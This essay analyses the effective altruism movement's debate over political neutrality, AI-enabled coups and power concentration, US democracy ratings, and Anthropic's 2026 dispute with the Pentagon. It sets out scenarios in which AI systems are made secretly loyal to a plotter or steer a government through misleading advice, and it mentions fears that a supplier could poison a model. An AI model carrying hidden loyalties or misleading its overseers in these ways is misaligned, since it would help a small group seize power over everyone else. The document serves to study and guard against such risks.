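Programming the robots to do nothing in a constitutional crisis may not be neutral in practice. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of the forces could win if the other 90% did nothing. Companies that sell AI to governments face a similar problem when they decide which uses to forbid, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Supporters of neutrality are right that a lot of useful work does not require judging anyone in office. But the least partisan safeguards mostly deal with secret loyalties and hacking. An audit for hidden objectives does little to stop a president whose AI systems are openly loyal. Stopping such a president requires limits on presidential power, which the president must accept or others must impose.

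Critics on the left could object that Davidson and colleagues rely heavily on AI companies to write and enforce rules against their own executives. The researchers reply that governments should make those rules compulsory. Compulsory rules help against a dangerous executive but not a dangerous government, and stronger government control of AI companies might make a power grab by officials easier. How much control to give the government therefore depends partly on whether people fear executives or officials more, and left and right may well disagree about that.

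The authors expect some leaders to try to remove the safeguards. They reply that a president cannot change a supplier's contract alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. They also argue from behind a "veil of ignorance", a philosopher's device for choosing rules as if one didn't know one's own position. Since nobody knows who will be able to stage a coup, even powerful people have reason to want protection against one. This is a good argument for acting early, but it is weaker for people who already hold office or lead the strongest AI company, because they have a fair idea of who would benefit.

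### Why general rules sound like an attack on Trump

The coup report came out three months into Donald Trump's second term, when his administration was dismissing large numbers of federal employees. One of its scenarios begins with "a popular president" who orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, and the president replaces staff with loyal AI. The scenario does not name Trump, but readers could take the president to be him.

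Davidson was more direct on the AXRP podcast. He gave Hungary and Venezuela as examples of countries where leaders had removed checks on their power, and said many commentators thought the same was happening "to a very large extent" in the United States. He also mentioned Trump's friction with the military over its role at protests. Davidson was reporting other people's opinions of American democracy, but a suspicious Republican could easily think this showed whom the report was about.

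Such a reader might also know that EA leans left and that its largest funders made pledges against Trump in 2016. Careful wording alone is unlikely to remove such suspicion.

The suspicion of partisanship is only partly fair. Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives and generals as well as heads of state, and their reasoning applies to dictatorships too. Clare's article appeared while Joe Biden was president. A record of criticising Democratic presidents by the same standard would be the best evidence of fairness, but researchers have had little chance to build one because nearly all this work dates from Trump's second term. Some effective altruists concluded that avoiding Trump's name gained them little, and called for open opposition.

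### How 80,000 Hours and MacAskill presented the cause

Hadshar also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a guide that 80,000 Hours published in April 2025 and updated that December. In it, 80,000 Hours counts AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, a much higher priority than the "emerging challenge" of 2024. The two problems differ slightly, since a small group could control all the important decisions without running a totalitarian state.

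Besides coups, Hadshar considers companies that become too rich for governments to control, and AI advisers that subtly mislead the public. In the main scenario, which has no coup, an invented company called Apex AI gains seats on the council that runs American AI development and supplies the systems that advise the council. By 2035, Apex and another company steer the government through thousands of small recommendations. Hadshar tells readers that the companies are made up and not meant to represent any real-world actors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a similar future in which elections continue while a handful of oligarchs decide American foreign policy.

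These stories present corporate power as the danger, which addresses part of the left's complaint that EA looks for danger in the wrong place. But they name no real company, president or party. Hadshar acknowledges in a note that the line between democratic backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political", and does not try to say which governments have crossed it.

80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It still advised most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Hadshar preferred the term "power concentration" to "power grabs" because it was less adversarial, although 80,000 Hours had also titled a piece *AI-enabled power grabs*.

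Later in 2025, William MacAskill argued that EA should take on the job of making the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence go well, meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as an expert. His list of possible causes included AI-enabled coups, "democracy preservation", space governance and using AI to improve decisions. He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time.

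MacAskill did not name any government that threatened democracy. His closest reference to Trump was a joke about wanting to "Make EA Great Again". Yet he criticised the movement for worrying too much about its public image since FTX failed. He thought EA would be controversial whatever it did, so further controversy would do it less harm. He wanted people to concentrate on making true and important arguments.

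Advocates of open opposition could use this argument, though MacAskill did not apply it to elections. The argument is weaker for donors who still see EA as neutral, because Zhang's results suggest they would lose the most trust.

### Whether warnings could cause a power grab

The coup report also includes a fictional character who seizes power for what he thinks is a good reason. Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the AI into a weapon, so he makes the project's systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Davidson and colleagues recognise that someone might attempt a coup because they believed holding back would lead to catastrophe.

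The same fear could affect whole parties, companies or governments. 80,000 Hours warns that people who think everyone else is gathering power may try to seize it first. Suppose a group values sharing power at 1, living under its rival at 0, and trying to take over first at 0.6, allowing for the chance of failure. If it thinks its rival will try to take over with probability *p*, holding back is worth 1 − *p*, so trying first is better once *p* is above 0.4. A warning meant to prevent a takeover could therefore provoke one by raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.5.

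Safeguards can reduce this danger. If each side can see how the other uses AI, it has less reason to fear a surprise, and if no one person can command the army's robots, a takeover is less likely to work. Davidson and colleagues hope that broad agreement against any small group seizing power would let powerful people keep each other in check. Hadshar adds that researchers should use less hostile language and favor work that a would-be dictator would find hard to exploit, such as audits, over detailed accounts of how to take over.

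These answers are good as long as each side can check what the others are doing, but weaker if one company or government is far ahead and can hide it. According to Davidson and colleagues, companies in April 2025 had no legal duty to publish the abilities of models they used only internally.

The argument also gives researchers a reason, apart from protecting EA's reputation, to be careful about calling a particular leader a future dictator. The leader's opponents may respond with extreme measures, and the leader may become more afraid of losing office. But once a takeover has begun, Singh's theory implies that staying silent to avoid taking sides would help the plotters, because they succeed when nobody publicly contradicts their claim to have won.

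### Naming China and naming the United States

Researchers have named foreign governments more freely. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as fairly mature democracies where backsliding has occurred, and refer readers to research on surveillance in China. They are less specific about rich liberal democracies, writing only that commentators have expressed concern about early signs of the same trend there.

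Political risk explains this difference better than the law, which lets American charities criticise their own government's conduct. Politicians in both US parties call China a dictatorship, and Venezuela's left-wing government has few defenders in either. Hungary is riskier to name, because Viktor Orbán, its prime minister when the report appeared, had many admirers among American conservatives. Mentioning Hungary and Venezuela together at least shows that the standard applies to both right and left. The current American president is the riskiest example, because millions of voters support him, as do the officials whom AI policy researchers want to advise.

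Even naming China has drawbacks for some organisations. Davidson and colleagues want governments to work towards international cooperation on AI, and an organisation that hopes to bring Chinese officials into an agreement has reason to be tactful about China's system of government.

However, the United States is the hardest country to discuss and, by the researchers' own reasoning, the one that matters most. In the Forum post *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson wrote that the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. A dictator in Hungary could do great harm to Hungarians, but a dictator in the leading AI country might be able to control everyone else as well.

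This complicates the popular argument that people who fear authoritarianism should help democracies beat China in AI. The argument has some force, because China's ruling party already faces few of the checks that AI might remove, so a Chinese lead could give very powerful technology directly to an authoritarian government. The goal also attracts a nonpartisan movement because both American parties can support it.

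But competition with China could also weaken American democracy. Five of the eight fictional scenarios in the coup report involve tension with a foreign power or an appeal to national security, which leaders use to centralise AI development or deploy military systems too quickly. In Hadshar's story, the US government brings all American AI development under one council because it fears China, and the same fear later helps Apex defeat a president's attempt to block its merger. An organisation that supports a national AI project to beat China might therefore stay neutral between Democrats and Republicans while making it easier for a president of either party to seize power.

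80,000 Hours lists building data centres in other democracies as one measure that guards against both China and the United States, because it would let more countries run advanced AI. The proposal favours neither American party and contains no accusation against any president. Officials in Washington might still dislike it, since it implies that American democracy could fail.

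## The dispute inside effective altruism over neutrality, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups mostly avoided naming Donald Trump, as did nearly everyone else with a public role in EA. From early 2025, members argued on the EA Forum about whether this restraint still protected the movement or had started to make it worse at its work.

### The case that politics is a blind spot

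The most thorough complaint came in a 2025 Forum post that called politics a blind spot of EA. Its writer thought that individual politicians were probably the most important single actors in AI governance and in most other causes EA cares about, but that prominent members talked about them in private and hardly ever in public.

The writer's first worry was that people misread this silence. Many members take their priorities from senior figures, and when those figures don't mention politics, members assume it can't be as serious as it looks. Newcomers who browse the Forum or the 80,000 Hours website conclude either that EA has missed something huge or that politics doesn't matter much. Institutions face no pressure to respond. Self-censorship also makes people less honest, because many effective altruists want to tell the public what they think but can't do so while hiding their opinion of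 the government. The writer suspected that audiences notice.

Neutrality also leaves gaps in what the movement knows. Few funders pay for research that requires judging particular politicians, partly because many donors prefer to give to charities or can legally give only to them. Organisations that do analyse the political situation rarely publish the results, so others can't build on them. As a result, the writer thought, many members treated the second Trump administration as if it were a somewhat more Republican version of Biden's. If a political project were the best opportunity available, people in EA would probably fail to notice. Staying out of campaigns also means people miss out on government jobs, because campaign work is a common route into the next administration.

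The post's best example is the cuts to foreign aid by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which surprised most of the movement. In September 2024, one participant in the discussion had estimated that a victory for Kamala Harris would bring about $16 billion more in aid over the term. That estimate assumed Trump would return to first-term aid levels, but the actual cuts went much deeper. Asked what better foresight could have achieved, the participant suggested appealing to Musk or preparing to keep parts of PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, running without the government, but admitted that both might have achieved little. The episode shows that EA was badly informed, but it is weaker evidence that better information would have saved many lives.

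The writer also took the reasons for caution seriously. People who become openly political can lose influence and funding, polarise both EA and its causes, and antagonise opponents, who may try to discredit them. Some of the reluctance comes from temperament, since effective altruists tend to dislike partisan fights and prefer problems that few others work on. Many also quote the title of Yudkowsky's "Politics is the Mind-Killer" as if the essay told them to avoid politics.

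The writer concluded that most of the community should stay largely nonpartisan, but that some members should discuss particular politicians openly, without claiming to speak for EA, and some should work directly with each party. Organisations could commission private political research, and a few more funders could support work that is unavoidably political. Event organisers could explain that they restrict partisan talk because of its risks, so that nobody assumes they think politics is unimportant. The writer followed the norm while criticising it, and never named Trump in the post.

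One commenter objected that the post did not show politics to be neglected or tractable, two of the tests EA applies to a new cause. Another replied that the post was not proposing a new cause, only asking people working on existing causes to understand the government they depend on. That is a fair reading, and it makes the main claim hard to reject, but it is harder to decide what people should do once they understand the situation.

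### Four positions

Suppose a president ignores a court order to stop using AI to monitor journalists. Supporters of strict neutrality would defend the court's authority in general terms and want EA's best-known members to stay out of any campaign against the president. People who want only organisations to be neutral would let a researcher call for the president's defeat as a private citizen. Those who want EA to include open partisans in both parties would have Republican members lobby Republican senators and Democratic members lobby Democratic ones. Those who want EA to oppose the president openly would make defeating the president an EA priority and fund the effort.

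The Center for Reducing Suffering argues for strict neutrality. Its essay warns that partisanship can alienate allies and adds to hostility between groups, which makes conflict, a major cause of suffering, more likely. It advises against left-wing stories about the evils of capitalism and right-wing ones about moral decay. An older Forum post, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, predicts that EA politicians would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party, because few EAs are right-wing and almost all live in districts where only a Democrat can win. A commenter on *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics* found the case for staying out almost trivially clear, because popular issues already have many people working on them and taking sides puts people off EA's other causes.

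Yet the Center for Reducing Suffering makes an exception for views that a movement should not tolerate, such as those of fanatics bent on domination. Anyone who believes a president is bent on domination could use this exception, or the Forum's exception for a party that wants to destroy civilisation. Strict neutrality therefore still requires someone to judge particular leaders, though less often.

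The blind-spot post and a comment from early 2026 come closest to the view that organisations should be neutral but individuals need not be. The comment is by an organiser of an unofficial event on democracy, held alongside the EA Global conference in San Francisco. The organiser said that CEA had not allowed talks on democracy at the conference itself, citing charity law. The organiser suspected that the real reason was fear of the administration, though someone at CEA who was not directly involved thought the policy had come from haste rather than strategy. American charities are allowed to discuss democracy, and the New York conference in October 2025 had a talk on preserving it, according to *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025). The organiser was willing to let CEA be cautious if separate groups took the political risks,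 but wanted it to be honest about its reasons.

This arrangement is legally simple, but it relies on outsiders to distinguish individuals from the movement. The movement's public statements also remain a poor guide to what its members believe, one of the problems the blind-spot post was meant to solve.

The same post recommends having open partisans in both parties, as the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and the cryptocurrency industry do, but its writer admitted not knowing how a left-leaning movement could do this. One reader proposed that members of the smaller political side post more often to make up for their numbers. By the 2024 survey's figures, each right-leaning member would have to write about 16 posts for every one by a left-leaning member. In another thread, a commenter complained that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding some right-wing and even centrist projects. The commenter added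 that the people they knew of with influence in the new administration had come through Twitter or the rationalist community, from which EA had distanced itself. If that is right, EA is partly responsible for its shortage of Republican allies.

Support for open opposition was easiest to find in the comments. One person wrote that nobody could coherently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter, and that stopping Trump was the most important task in the world. A similar post in 2025 had scored minus 29. When its writer asked why, a reader blamed the style and offered a rewrite by ChatGPT that presented Trump as a risk factor for stable totalitarianism.

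A more careful post on anti-fascism, from March 2026, scored 167. The two scores are not evidence that opinion had changed, because the later post took no side between parties. Its writer borrowed a comparison from a talk by Toby Ord. A climber can see a cloud on a mountain from below, but cannot identify the step at which they entered it. Authoritarianism may arrive the same way, so the writer asked readers to decide in advance on a specific, observable event that would make opposing it one of their priorities. This suggestion would suit a nonpartisan movement, since people have less opportunity to bend a standard if they choose it before anyone breaks it.

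### Brennan's case for giving to candidates

The blogger Ozy Brennan went further than most Forum writers by naming both the danger and the people to fund. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, published in late 2025, began with Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Brennan argued that since returning to office, Trump had replaced independent officials with loyalists, prosecuted people who had investigated him, defied court orders and withheld money that Congress had allocated. Brennan conceded that, unlike some other leaders, Trump had neither managed to bring the courts under his control by law nor arrested his political enemies in large numbers.

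The other two arguments are about aid and AI. Brennan said American foreign aid saved 3.3 million lives a year, and expected a Democratic president to restore some of the money, because aid had been a bipartisan programme for decades and few voters choose a candidate based on it. On AI, Brennan thought that if very capable systems arrived by about 2030, the current administration would write the rules for them, with advice from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose profits depend on light regulation.

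Brennan recommended giving directly to candidates because campaigns pay less for advertising than outside groups do and can plan their own spending. Federal law caps a donor at $7,000 per candidate, half for the primary and half for the general election, so Dustin Moskovitz can give no more than anyone else. Giving the maximum to all eight recommended candidates would cost $64,000. Two of them, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, were state legislators with a record on AI safety. The rest were mostly moderates who might win Republican-held seats, and Brennan told progressive readers to support them even if they disliked the candidates' views.

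The cap partly answers Lechterman's worry about rich people drowning out everyone else, although $64,000 is still far more than most voters can afford. But Brennan did not compare these donations with other ways to do good, as a reader pointed out. Figures from 80,000 Hours and Ord allow a rough estimate. If an extra vote costs $100 to $1,000, then $64,000 buys 64 to 640 votes. In a competitive House race with 300,000 voters, each vote has roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of deciding the result. If all eight races were like that, the donor would have about a 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 chance of changing one result. Whether this does more good than buying malaria nets depends on how much one seat matters, which Brennan did not estimate. The price per vote also comes from presidential advertising, and an early donation to a little-known candidate may do better.

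Brennan made an exception for people willing to work for the Trump administration. Brennan thought they should not donate and should probably take the job, because officials who refused to go along with Trump had restrained him in his first term. So even an open opponent wanted some effective altruists to stay acceptable to the government, which requires them to keep quiet in public.

### Doubts about the danger and about EA's usefulness

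Some members thought the alarm was exaggerated. In an early 2025 thread on protecting American democracy, one commenter predicted that Trump would not seriously harass former officials, openly defy a court order, seek a third term or interfere with elections. The commenter said newspapers put the worst possible interpretation on whatever Trump said, and defended his dismissals of officials as democratic, arguing that voters can hold government employees to account only through the president they elect.

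Later events count against some of these predictions. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the administration prosecuted James Comey, a former FBI director, and a federal court held part of the executive branch in contempt for disobeying a ruling. The argument about dismissals has held up better. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down protections against dismissal for the heads of independent agencies. Nine in ten of the political scientists Bright Line Watch surveyed called the decision a threat to democracy, but someone who thinks elected presidents should control the executive branch could call it a gain.

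Other dissenters saw threats from the left. Their best-known exchange on the Forum was under the post *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), which blamed the danger to democracy on underlying forces rather than on one candidate. A commenter who described himself as a libertarian centrist with traditionalist tendencies thought the post was an elaborate case for stopping Trump. His examples of left-wing authoritarianism included threats to impeach Supreme Court justices and interference with states' power to make their own laws on issues such as abortion. He also argued that a left-leaning press exaggerated fears about the right and had hidden Joe Biden's decline. Another libertarian replied that several of these were ordinary policy disputes and that the constitution allows Congress to remove justices. He asked the commenter to name another democracy where a major candidate had refused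 to accept defeat in a national election.

That reply answers the examples well but requires too much, since losing candidates in several countries have disputed results. The point about the press is more useful, because a movement whose members mostly read the same newspapers will hear more about one side's abuses. Still, that is a reason to check claims about Trump carefully rather than to assume that both parties are equally dangerous.

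A few people doubted that losing democracy would make the world worse overall. One was unsure whether democracy speeds up economic growth, and thought that effects on animals might outweigh those on people. A critic answered that the real question was what would replace democracy in the United States, and that people's well-being depends on more than growth.

The largest group of dissenters accepted the danger but doubted EA could help. A commenter on *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* disliked Trump as much as anyone but thought too many powerful groups were already working against him. Another wrote that lawsuits were the main tool against authoritarianism in the United States and that other people were already bringing them. A third cited the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI as evidence of EA's poor political instincts. One supporter of political work thought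 Harris's campaign, which had raised about $2 billion, could still have used more smart, empirically minded people. A sceptic answered that lack of intelligence had little to do with the result, and doubted that a movement of highly educated, mostly white people with technical backgrounds could explain why so many Latino voters had chosen Trump.

Defenders of political work replied that EA could evaluate organisations rather than run campaigns. They cited Power for Democracies, a research group that compares interventions in different countries and had published its first three recommendations. Evaluation fits EA's skills better than campaigning does, and it does not require the movement to endorse anyone. One commenter, a critic from the left, wanted members to use EA's connections to the AI industry to press Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop presenting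 AI as a contest with China and to cut ties with the defence contractor Palantir. A sceptic answered that Anthropic was unlikely to act against its own interests just because effective altruists asked it to.

### Ratings and forecasts of American democracy

Ratings by organisations that study democracy are one measure of the danger, and three of them fell notably for the United States in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) now classifies the country as an "electoral democracy", in which elections work but checks on the government are weaker, after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy. *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026) reports a record low in the Economist Intelligence Unit's rating, and Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) describes a decline that began 20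 years ago.

| Rating and scale | Latest score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch, 0–100 | 60 (July 2026) | 67 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 |
| V-Dem Institute, 0–1 | 0.57 (for 2025) | 0.80 or higher before 2017 |
| Freedom House, 0–100 | 81 | 93 in 2005 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, 0–10 | 7.65 | "flawed democracy", the label for scores from 6 to 8 |

In September 2026, Schmitz reported in *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* that International IDEA also rated U.S. democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement. In November, Freedom House listed government accountability and the media as areas of "serious concern", five other areas as under pressure and one as stable.

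The ratings agree on the direction, but they are not fully independent, because several rely on the judgement of academics. Conservatives have reason to be wary of a panel like the political scientists in the Bright Line Watch survey. Democrats on that panel outnumber Republicans 8.5 to 1, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026). The panel as a whole also strongly supports statehood for Washington, D.C., which would probably give Democrats two more senators.

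But bias cannot easily explain why its rating rose seven points during Trump's term. Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) reports that federal judges, lawyers and law professors in a separate survey rated the rule of law at its lowest in at least a decade, and that experts "across the political spectrum" saw important threats. Bias probably did not create the decline, though it may exaggerate it.

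In the July survey, 55% of political scientists described the current system as having free and fair elections with moderate checks on power. Another 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, and only 1% thought that those in power could not be voted out. They expected a score of 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat does. The expected gap between the two kinds of Republican, 18 points, is more than three times the 5-point gap between a Republican without Trump's endorsement and a Democrat. This favours having allies inside the Republican Party, who could influence its primaries, over treating the whole party as the opponent.

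Because a low score is not a probability of dictatorship, Forum members turned to forecasts. In October 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts* listed a forecast from the site Metaculus that put the chance of the Economist Intelligence Unit no longer classifying the United States as a democracy before 2030 at 25%. By March 2026 the figure was 17%. The chance that Trump would hold power beyond 2028 was 3% on both dates. Brennan cited a different Metaculus question, with fewer forecasts, on which forecasters put the chance of the country no longer being a democracy by 2030 at 10%. The estimates depend heavily on what people mean by losing democracy.

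Sceptics with good forecasting records thought even these numbers might be misleading. A former top trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, called its questions on democracy biased and badly worded. He thought the chance of Trump being president in March 2029 without a constitutional amendment was below 5%, though he also called Trump's presidency awful and worse than he had expected. Another leading forecaster said it would take open disobedience of the Supreme Court, or at least an end to the Senate's filibuster, to raise their estimate of an authoritarian takeover above 5%. The Toronto writer later asked people to set this kind of threshold.

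Markets that use real money also tend to make unlikely events look likelier than they are when the bets take years to settle. For example, a contract that pays a dollar if Trump stays in power might cost 5 cents. Someone who thinks this very unlikely can bet against it by paying 95 cents, for a profit of 5 cents four years later. That is a return of about 1.3% a year, less than a savings account often pays, so few people bother to correct the price.

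*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate* draws the opposite conclusion, that forecasts had not reflected the decline and that effective altruists should trust experts instead. Its main comparison is wrong because it sets the forecasts' small movements between October 2025 and March 2026 against a 14-point fall in expert ratings that took place between November 2024 and April 2025. Over nearly the same months as the forecasts, experts raised their rating from 54 to 57, and forecasts on the Metaculus question about the Economist Intelligence Unit's label also became slightly more hopeful.

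Bright Line Watch and Metaculus now run an index that avoids some of these problems. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* explains that it averages the probabilities of 39 events, such as a court blocking the certification of an election over fraud claims. In *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Scott Alexander liked its transparency but worried about who chooses the questions. One question counts buying a cryptocurrency linked to the president as a possible bribe, which has so far been a Republican form of corruption. The index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. These figures don't measure the chance that democracy ends, because the events averaged differ in seriousness.

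By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still being tracked for 2025–2026 had happened. Bright Line Watch found that experts have tended to predict too many bad events, so it adjusts their forecasts. But Metaculus forecasters expected the experts' rating to fall to 51 by the end of 2026, which would be a new low.

The evidence supports serious concern but not the belief that dictatorship is the most likely outcome. It also provides little information about AI. For example, a forecast that Trump will leave office in 2029 does not cover how much control over military AI his successor will inherit.

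### A break-even calculation

Members who agree about all these numbers can still disagree about whether to speak out. A simple inequality shows why. Speaking out is worthwhile when

*r* × *f* × *H* > *L* × *V*

Here *r* is the chance of an authoritarian takeover if EA stays quiet, *f* is the fraction of that risk that speaking out removes, and *H* is the harm a takeover would do. *V* is the value of EA's influence with the people it would offend by speaking out, and *L* is the share of that influence it would lose.

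The following numbers are invented. Suppose EA's influence is worth 1 unit and the harm would be 10,000 units. The risk of that harm is 10%, speaking out removes a thousandth of the risk, and EA loses half its influence by doing so. The gain is 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1, and the loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so EA should speak out. The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented change | Gain | Cost | Better choice |
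|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 | Speak out |
| Risk is 3% | 0.3 | 0.5 | Stay quiet |
| Speaking out removes 1/100,000 of the risk | 0.01 | 0.5 | Stay quiet |
| Influence is worth 10 units | 1 | 5 | Stay quiet |
| EA loses 5% of its influence | 1 | 0.05 | Speak out |

Forum users argued most about *r*, the risk, but *f*, the share of the danger that speaking out would remove, is usually more important. To be worthwhile, speaking out has to remove at least 1/5,000 of the danger if the risk is 25%, and about 1/600 if it is 3%. So a large disagreement about the state of democracy changes the requirement only about eightfold, while estimates of how much a small movement can affect national politics could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The dissenters who thought EA had no advantage were therefore asking the most important question, and their opponents rarely answered it with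 a number.

If opposition from a left-leaning movement makes Republicans rally around the president, *f* is negative, and speaking out does harm even if EA has no influence to lose.

The value of influence is also uncertain. Influence could be very valuable if this administration is in office when AI becomes capable enough to transform the world, because good advice might prevent a catastrophe. It has little value if officials already regard EA as an enemy, although EA could still lose the trust of later Republican governments.

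The calculation comes out differently for individuals. At the hopeful end of the range, Brennan's donor has a 1 in 500 chance of changing one result. If that result would remove 1% of the national risk (another invented and probably generous figure), then *f* is 1/50,000 and the gain is 0.02. The donation passes the test if it reduces EA's influence by less than 2%. That is very likely for an unknown programmer but less likely for a famous funder, who would have to achieve much more to justify the damage. The inequality leaves out money, so the donor also needs to consider whether the $64,000 would do more good elsewhere.

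Letting each person decide whether to speak out creates another problem, because any harm affects the whole movement. If 20 well-known members each estimate *f* and make honest mistakes in both directions, the most optimistic one may speak out even when the other 19 think it unwise. Members can reduce this risk by consulting each other first, but that is difficult in a community that avoids the subject.

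The blind-spot post's proposal for private political research passes the test most easily because it uses up almost no influence and so needs to reduce the danger only slightly. The research could also help people estimate *f* before they decide whether to speak publicly.

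## The US government turns on effective altruism, 2026

While members of EA argued about whether to openly oppose the Trump administration, its senior officials began attacking EA by name. Their hostility grew out of a contract dispute with Anthropic, an AI company whose leaders say they are not effective altruists.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the terms for the Pentagon had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

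That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 he published an essay calling for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The same month Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

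Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

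Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, his under secretary for research. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

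### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it.

In California, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and cannot see what users ask the model. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version.

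Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin thought it had not proved this, partly because Michael had complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

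On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Neomi Rao joined his opinion, and Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas and Rao are both Trump appointees. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing they had dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are.

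On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Unless a higher court changes one of the rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but the government may not enforce the wider bans.

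### When a general rule meets a particular government

Anthropic's two limits are about as nonpartisan as a safeguard can be. They name no leader and were already in force under Joe Biden. But a rule like this only matters when a government wants to be free to do what it forbids, and keeping the rule then means defying that government. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. The dispute was about who could rule out a use in advance, yet a day after Amodei's refusal, Trump described it as an attack by the radical left.

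The case is an imperfect example of what people fear about AI-enabled authoritarianism. Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly that Claude might make mistakes, whereas the worry about coups is that Claude might be very good at carrying out orders that a leader's soldiers would have refused. The limit on surveillance addresses that worry more directly, because it would protect Americans from their own government even if the technology were flawless.

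Hegseth's best argument was that an elected president, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. People who study AI-enabled coups fear tech executives too, so they cannot dismiss this argument. Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested that officials phone the company when they wanted an exception to one of the limits, and no commander would want to make that call in a crisis. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) made the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

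That is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch to another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. It is not a good reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Requiring that uses be "lawful" is also a weak safeguard where the law has not caught up with the technology, or where the official who gives an order also decides whether it is legal.

The limits gave Anthropic less power than either side implied, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the government could have broken them without the company noticing.

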